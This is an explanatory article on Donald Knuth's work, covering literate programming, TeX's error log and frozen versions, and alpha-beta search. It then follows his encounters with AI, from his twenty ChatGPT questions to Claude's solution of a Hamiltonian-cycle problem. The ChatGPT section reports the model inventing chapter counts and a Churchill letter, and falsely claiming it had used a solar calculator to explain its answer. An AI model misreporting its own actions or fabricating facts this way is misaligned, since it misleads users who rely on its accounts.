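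A WEB file is a series of short numbered sections, most of which contain an explanation in English and some code. One program, WEAVE, turns the file into a typeset document with cross-references and an index. Another, TANGLE, extracts the code and puts it in the order the compiler requires, so the programmer can write the sections in whatever order is easiest to explain.

The programming language Pascal, for example, requires a program's global variables, which every part of the program can use, to be declared together near the beginning. A reader who met all of TeX's global variables at once would not know what most of them were for. In his draft of the new program, Knuth (1982) put a placeholder there, labeled as the global variables, and spread the declarations over nearly 100 sections, each next to the code that needs it. *Breaking paragraphs into lines*, a translation of one part of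 TeX into the language C that keeps Knuth's comments, has one of these declarations in section 814. The variable holds the last line of the paragraph that TeX has just set, and Knuth explains that TeX uses the line's width to determine how much space to leave above a formula.

In 1986 Jon Bentley, who wrote a programming column for *Communications of the ACM*, asked Knuth for a literate program to print. Bentley wanted it to read a text and list its k most common words, with a count for each. Knuth's solution took up several pages. It counted words as it read the text and stored them letter by letter in a data structure that let words with the same beginning share space.

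Bentley then asked Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs, who had given the Unix operating system its way of connecting small programs in a chain, to review Knuth's program. McIlroy praised the explanation and the data structure. He then solved the same problem with six standard Unix commands, which put each word on its own line, changed capitals to lowercase, sorted the words to group identical ones, counted each group, sorted the groups by size and printed the first k. He compared Knuth's program to a Fabergé egg. He argued that few people would ever need exactly this program and that a sensible engineer would build it from existing parts.

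Bentley had asked for a demonstration of literate programming, and Knuth showed that a magazine reader could follow an original and fairly difficult program from beginning to end. McIlroy showed that most of the code was unnecessary, and his version is easier to change, but a chain of six commands leaves hardly anything to explain. Somebody also had to write the sorting command, a long program whose maintainers would benefit from a good explanation. Programmers often retell the exchange as a defeat for Knuth, but the two men were really disagreeing about what programmers should spend their time on. Knuth later complained to Feigenbaum that programmers now mostly assemble code from libraries, and asked, "Where's the fun in that?"

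Few programmers have taken up literate programming. Knuth has repeated Bentley's explanation that few people are good at programming, few are good at writing, and the method requires both skills.

### The error log and the frozen design

Knuth began logging his changes to TeX on the first day of debugging, and he later published the whole list. By September 1988 it had 865 entries in 15 categories, from typing mistakes to what he called surprises, where parts of the program interacted in ways he had not foreseen. Six of the categories cover improvements rather than bugs, which Knuth included because he reasoned that a design needing improvement had been wrong. He kept no log while first debugging the rewritten version, so the total is no use for comparing TeX with other software, but the individual entries are instructive.

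Entry 422 concerns linear probing, whose speed Knuth had worked out in 1962. TeX used it to store the names of commands, and sometimes deleted a name by emptying its slot. Since a search stops at the first empty slot, this could hide other names stored further along. Knuth had made the same mistake as a beginner in the 1950s, and Volume 3 of TAOCP warns in italics that the obvious way of deleting doesn't work. Still, he didn't notice it in TeX until August 1979, because ordinary documents hardly ever triggered it.

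Knuth blamed his first test file, which had looked too much like a real book. For the new TeX he wrote one called TRIP, full of combinations that no ordinary user would type, and it later exposed bugs in hundreds of other people's versions. He reported that he kept making the same kinds of mistakes even though he logged them.

Users kept asking for new features, and Knuth wanted to get back to TAOCP. He made a last round of changes in 1989, which let TeX handle larger character sets and hyphenate several languages in one document. *Bugs in Computers & Typesetting, 1989* (1989), his list of corrections, gives September 30 as the date TeX 3.0 and METAFONT 2.0 were fully defined. Since then he has only corrected errors. Each new release of TeX adds a digit of π to the version number, which has reached 3.141592653, and METAFONT's number approaches e in the same way. When Knuth dies, the version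 numbers are to become exactly π and e, and any remaining bugs are to be officially treated as features.

He now reviews bug reports only once every several years. The TeX Users Group (TUG) lists his reviews in 2008, 2014 and 2021, and is keeping the bugs his volunteers have accepted since then for the next review, due in 2029.

Because Knuth froze TeX, a document from the 1980s should still come out the same, but the original program cannot produce PDF files or use most modern fonts. Other people have added these abilities in successors such as pdfTeX and LuaTeX, which need their own names because Knuth reserves "TeX" for fully compatible programs. Most users type their documents in LaTeX, a set of commands that Leslie Lamport built on top of TeX in the early 1980s. LaTeX is standard for papers in mathematics and very common in physics and computer science, though most authors in other fields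 use word processors. Wikipedia's editors also type formulas in TeX's notation, and Adobe's page-layout program InDesign chooses line breaks by a method derived from Knuth and Plass's.

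## How Knuth came to comment on AI

For most of his career, Knuth worked near AI researchers but did not become one. TeX first ran on the computer at their Stanford laboratory, and he liked the problems they worked on. His best-known contribution to the field is about counting, and he had little to say about whether machines could think.

### Game trees and early opinions

A chess program looks ahead by considering each of its moves, each reply, and so on. With b possible moves per turn, looking d turns ahead leads to b^d final positions. The program scores these and works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta search gives the same answer but skips moves that cannot affect it. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a score of 5. If it then finds a reply to a second move that would hold it to 3, it can drop the second move without examining the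 other replies.

In 1975 Knuth and Ronald Moore published a proof that the method is correct and an analysis of how much work it saves. If the program always happens to try the best move first, and d is even, it examines only

2b^(d/2) − 1

final positions. With ten moves per turn and a depth of four, that is 199 instead of 10,000.

To see why, suppose the position is worth exactly 5 to the program. Showing that the program can get at least 5 requires examining one good move at each of its turns and all b replies at each of the opponent's. Half the turns belong to the opponent, so this involves b^(d/2) final positions. Showing that the opponent can hold the program to 5 takes another b^(d/2), with the roles reversed. The two sets share only the position reached when both sides play their best moves. No method can establish the value with fewer positions. However, alpha-beta saves nothing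 if the program tries the worst moves first, so chess programmers work hard at guessing which moves are good.

Nils Nilsson, the department chair to whom Knuth later sent his request to retire, was an AI researcher. In his 2009 history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, he credits Knuth with the remark that AI could by then do nearly everything that requires "thinking" but very little of what people and animals do without thinking. Chess was the obvious example of the first kind of task, and walking across a cluttered room would be an example of the second.

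Knuth said more about AI in a 2019 interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman. He thought that AI researchers had perhaps advanced computer science more than any other group, because trying to imitate intelligence kept giving them good problems. But he found machine learning "hard to trust", since even the people who worked with it had no idea what the machine had learned. He also worried that people would believe too soon that they had succeeded, because he saw a huge gap between understanding something and giving the illusion of understanding it. He did not call real machine intelligence impossible, but he saw nothing getting closer to it. He suggested that if anyone worked out how cognition happens, it might be by studying ant colonies, where one can at least see which ants have communicated with each other.

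Knuth had also used an imaginary AI to study how mathematicians think differently from computer scientists. In Mansour's *Interview with Don Knuth* (2021), he described reading random samples of the literature in both fields and asking what he would have to teach a computer before it could have come up with the same ideas. He did not predict when a computer might be able to do so.

### Twenty questions for ChatGPT

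In April 2023, while cycling home, Knuth thought of twenty questions for ChatGPT. He wrote them down before seeing any answers and had a graduate student enter them on April 7. Knuth (2023) then sent the results, with his comments, to Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the mathematical software Mathematica, and later posted the letter online because people kept asking about it. He was interested in the form of the answers, not the answers themselves, so he chose questions that called for very different abilities, from writing a sonnet that is also a haiku to devising a recipe with blueberries, granola and wonton skin.

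He called the responses "extremely impressive". The prose, he thought, was better than 99% of what people write. When he asked for a sentence made up only of five-letter words, five of the eight words had five letters, which he considered better than most people could do. But several of the best-written answers were wrong:

- He asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]. Binomial coefficients count the ways to choose k things from n, and mathematicians extend them to negative numbers. ChatGPT replied that Mathematica returns 0, that 0 is incorrect and that no correct value exists. According to Knuth, the correct value is 0 and Mathematica returns 1.
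- He asked how many chapters there are in *The Haj*, a novel by Leon Uris. ChatGPT gave 51 and an epilogue, in three parts with 18, 17 and 16 chapters. The book has 77 chapters and no epilogue. (Knuth's correction has a slip of its own, since he says there are four parts and then lists five.)
- He asked whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday. ChatGPT explained that many factors affect share prices, but not that the market is closed on Saturdays.

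The answer about *The Haj* bothered Knuth most. He thought it was the best answer so far until he checked it, and he noted how credible its confident tone made the "made-up nonsense". The invented chapter counts add up to the invented total. ChatGPT had also quoted a 1941 letter from Churchill about the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, and Knuth believed the letter was fabricated. He asked how anyone trains an AI to make up such convincing lies.

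Knuth may have graded one of ChatGPT's answers too generously. His father had once asked ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, where and when the sun would be directly overhead in Japan, and was disappointed when it replied, "Why do you ask?" When Knuth put the question to ChatGPT, it named Kagoshima, which is too far north for the sun ever to be directly overhead. Knuth then asked, "Why did you say that?", and ChatGPT described how it had entered the date and location into a solar calculator. He gave this reply top marks because it had understood what "you" and "that" referred to. But ChatGPT had no solar calculator to use at that time, so its explanation was made up.

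Twenty questions, each asked once, can't establish how often a system goes wrong, but Knuth saw in the answers the same gap between understanding and the appearance of it that he had described to Fridman. He told Wolfram that the topic was too important to ignore completely but was "emphatically not for me". He decided to leave such research to others and spend his time on concepts that are "authentic and trustworthy".

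He touched on the dangers, writing that a column by the AI critic Gary Marcus "brilliantly describes the terrifying consequences of these developments". He also observed that novelists had imagined superintelligent machines for decades but not the stage before them, when millions of people would have free access to machines that were, say, 0.01% intelligent. He didn't develop either point. He doesn't take a position on regulating AI or estimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, either in this letter or in his 2026 notes about Claude.

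A month later, Knuth asked Wolfram how to define a Mathematica function that turns a hexadecimal string such as "2b" into a number, and whether he could use the language's ^^ operator to do it. He added in a postscript that perhaps he should have asked ChatGPT. Wolfram suggested a different built-in function, then gave Knuth's question, word for word, to GPT-4, a stronger model. It produced one line of code that put "16^^" in front of the string and had Mathematica evaluate the result. Knuth called this the best possible answer. Unlike Wolfram's suggestion, it did what he had asked. He was also amazed that GPT-4 had recognized the language, since he had never named it.

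### *Claude's Cycles*

Knuth next wrote about AI nearly three years later, this time about his own work. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) opens with the words "Shock! Shock!" Knuth had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks.

The problem came up while Knuth was writing about Hamiltonian cycles for TAOCP. It concerns m³ points, each labeled with three numbers i, j and k from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, and each arrow raises a different one of the numbers by 1, wrapping from m − 1 back to 0. When m = 3, the arrows from 012 lead to 112, 022 and 010. The task is to divide all 3m³ arrows among three Hamiltonian cycles, each of which visits every point once. Knuth wanted a general rule for every m greater than 2, since Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider had proved in 1982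 that m = 2 is impossible.

Knuth had solved m = 3 himself. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, so a general rule probably existed, but the separate solutions did not show what it was. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude in Knuth's exact words and told it to update a file of notes immediately after every program it ran. Knuth could later follow the search through these notes.

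At each point, the three cycles must leave by different arrows, and there are six ways to assign them. For m = 3, there are 6²⁷ combinations, about a billion trillion. Claude first tried simple formulas for the assignment, which failed, and then a brute-force search, which was too slow. It also built one Hamiltonian cycle from a back-and-forth pattern, but could not divide the remaining arrows into two more cycles.

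The first real progress came in exploration 15, when Claude sorted the points into layers by the remainder s when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arrow raises one number by 1, so it leads from one layer to the next. This made the searches much easier. In exploration 18, a program found a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second, and Claude then used simulated annealing, a kind of random search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a dead end. But these methods found only individual solutions, as Stappers's earlier search had, and Claude concluded "Need pure math" in its notes after exploration 25.

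Exploration 27 nearly worked, producing three routes that were each Hamiltonian for every m from 3 to 9 but conflicted at 3(m − 1) of the points. Two explorations later, Claude proved that this whole approach could not succeed. It went back to a solution from exploration 20 and found that the choice of arrows in each layer depended on only one of the numbers. In exploration 31, Claude turned that pattern into a short program that gave correct solutions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The session had lasted about an hour.

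The rule for the first of Claude's three cycles is:

- If s = 0, raise i if j = m − 1; otherwise raise k.
- If s is between 0 and m − 1, raise k if i = m − 1; otherwise raise j.
- If s = m − 1, raise k if i = 0; otherwise raise j.

For m = 3, the cycle passes through the nine points with i = 0 in this order:

| Point (ijk) | s | Number to raise | Next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 1 | j | 002 |
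| 002 | 2 | k | 000 |
| 000 | 0 | k | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | j | 011 |
| 011 | 2 | k | 012 |
| 012 | 0 | k | 010 |
| 010 | 1 | j | 020 |
| 020 | 2 | k | 021 |
| 021 | 0 | i | 121 |

It then goes through the nine points with i = 1 and the nine with i = 2, and returns to 022.

The table also shows the main idea of Knuth's proof. Its three points with s = 0 are 000, 012 and 021. Their last numbers are 0, 2 and 1, so k goes up by 2 each time (wrapping around from 2 to 1). Counting by twos around a circle of m numbers reaches all of them if m is odd, so the route visits all m points with i = 0 and s = 0. Getting from each of these to the next takes m steps, which accounts for all m² points with i = 0. If m is even, counting by twos reaches only half the numbers. For m = 4, the same rule leaves i = 0 after eight of the sixteen points and never completes the cycle.

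Claude had found the rule and checked it for five values of m, but had not proved it. Stappers tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof that it works for all odd m. By March 4, Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, had put online a version of Knuth's proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Knuth also asked how special Claude's solution was. For m = 3 there are 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles, and 996 of them extend to every odd m in the way Claude's do. He then found 760 solutions made up entirely of such cycles. Claude's was one of them, and none of the others he looked at seemed nicer. Maximilian Reitbauer soon found a simpler one by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and a smaller Claude model. It was number 369 on Knuth's list. Knuth remarked that he would have found it himself if he had gone through all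 760, though he made the list only after he had learned from Claude's solution what kind of rule to look for.

The session did not always run smoothly. Claude sometimes stopped on random errors, and when Stappers restarted it, some earlier results were lost. He also had to keep reminding it to write its notes. These reminders are the only coaching Knuth describes for odd m, so the mathematical ideas seem to have been Claude's. For even m, Claude had found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule. When Stappers asked it to continue, it eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly. A second attempt of about four hours was also unsuccessful. Claude spent the end of it speeding up its searches instead of looking for a construction, and did better only after Stappers suggested a solver from Google's open-source toolkit.

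Other people settled the even case with OpenAI's models. On March 4 Ho Boon Suan, in Singapore, sent Knuth a program by GPT-5.3-codex for every even m from 8 upward. Ho had tested it on values as high as 2,000, where there are 8 billion points. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that the program always works, which Ho did not edit. Knuth, who had written the proof for odd m himself, called this one "apparently flawless." Solutions for 4 and 6 were already known, so this completed the problem. Keston Aquino-Michaels used GPT and Claude together to find a considerably simpler construction for even m.

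Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", and he celebrated what he called a dramatic advance in creative problem solving. He also asked readers not to write to him about it, because he had to get back to his book and felt much better qualified to write about other things. But he had already extended the note with other people's results in a revision dated March 6. A writer for TUG had not known that language models could reason like this, but was more surprised that Knuth had taken the time to write six pages about one.

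### From surprise to lecture

In a 1985 Stanford seminar, Knuth and his students tried to improve on Edsger Dijkstra's self-stabilizing systems, networks of processors that return to normal operation from any starting state, by giving each processor fewer possible states. This was the toughest of the fifty or so problems Knuth tackled in those seminars. Knuth reports on his news page that in March 2026 Aquino-Michaels found exact solutions for up to six processors and better bounds for up to ten. Aquino-Michaels used language models as research agents, along with Lean and other software that searches for solutions to logical conditions, so the results are only partly due to the models.

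In May, Knuth announced "three more 'AI' surprises". GPT-5.4, with coaching from Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, had found three improvements to *Signed Skeletons*, a note Knuth wrote in 2020 in memory of the mathematician John Conway. A Korean friend, Soojin Nam, also used Claude to find a serious bug in SPIDERS, a program Knuth had put online about 25 years earlier as an especially instructive example. Nam told him how to fix it.

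By the end of the year, AI had become part of Knuth's daily work. Readers were using it to find so many errors in his books that he had temporarily stopped accepting new reports. On December 3, 2026, he gave his 30th annual Christmas lecture at Stanford, titled "Claude and *The Art of Computer Programming*". The abstract, in Stanford University's *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), describes the new AI tools as "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago", but now "amazingly helpful". The lecture was to cover how they were working out for him as he wrote new material and revised the old volumes.

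Stanford made the recording private after the livestream, and Faisal gives the fullest account of what Knuth said. According to Faisal, Knuth told the audience that he, like most people, had felt the world shift under his feet in December 2025. On his own news page, though, Knuth dates the first time AI greatly surprised him to *Claude's Cycles*, two months later. He may well have noticed other people's excitement before he had reason to share it.

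Faisal also describes a printout of a scolding Knuth gave Wolfram in 2022 for sending him a GPT-generated program to debug. If this is the exchange Knuth put online, both the date and the tone are wrong. That letter is from April 2023. In it, Knuth thanks Wolfram for his detailed reply, mentions some code Wolfram had shown him the day before, and says he understands why people are paying attention to ChatGPT.

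Faisal reports that Knuth said he wished human readers had found the errors in his books earlier. The emails now also contain answers to research problems he left open in his chapters, and he has added a "BREAKING NEWS" section to his website for them.
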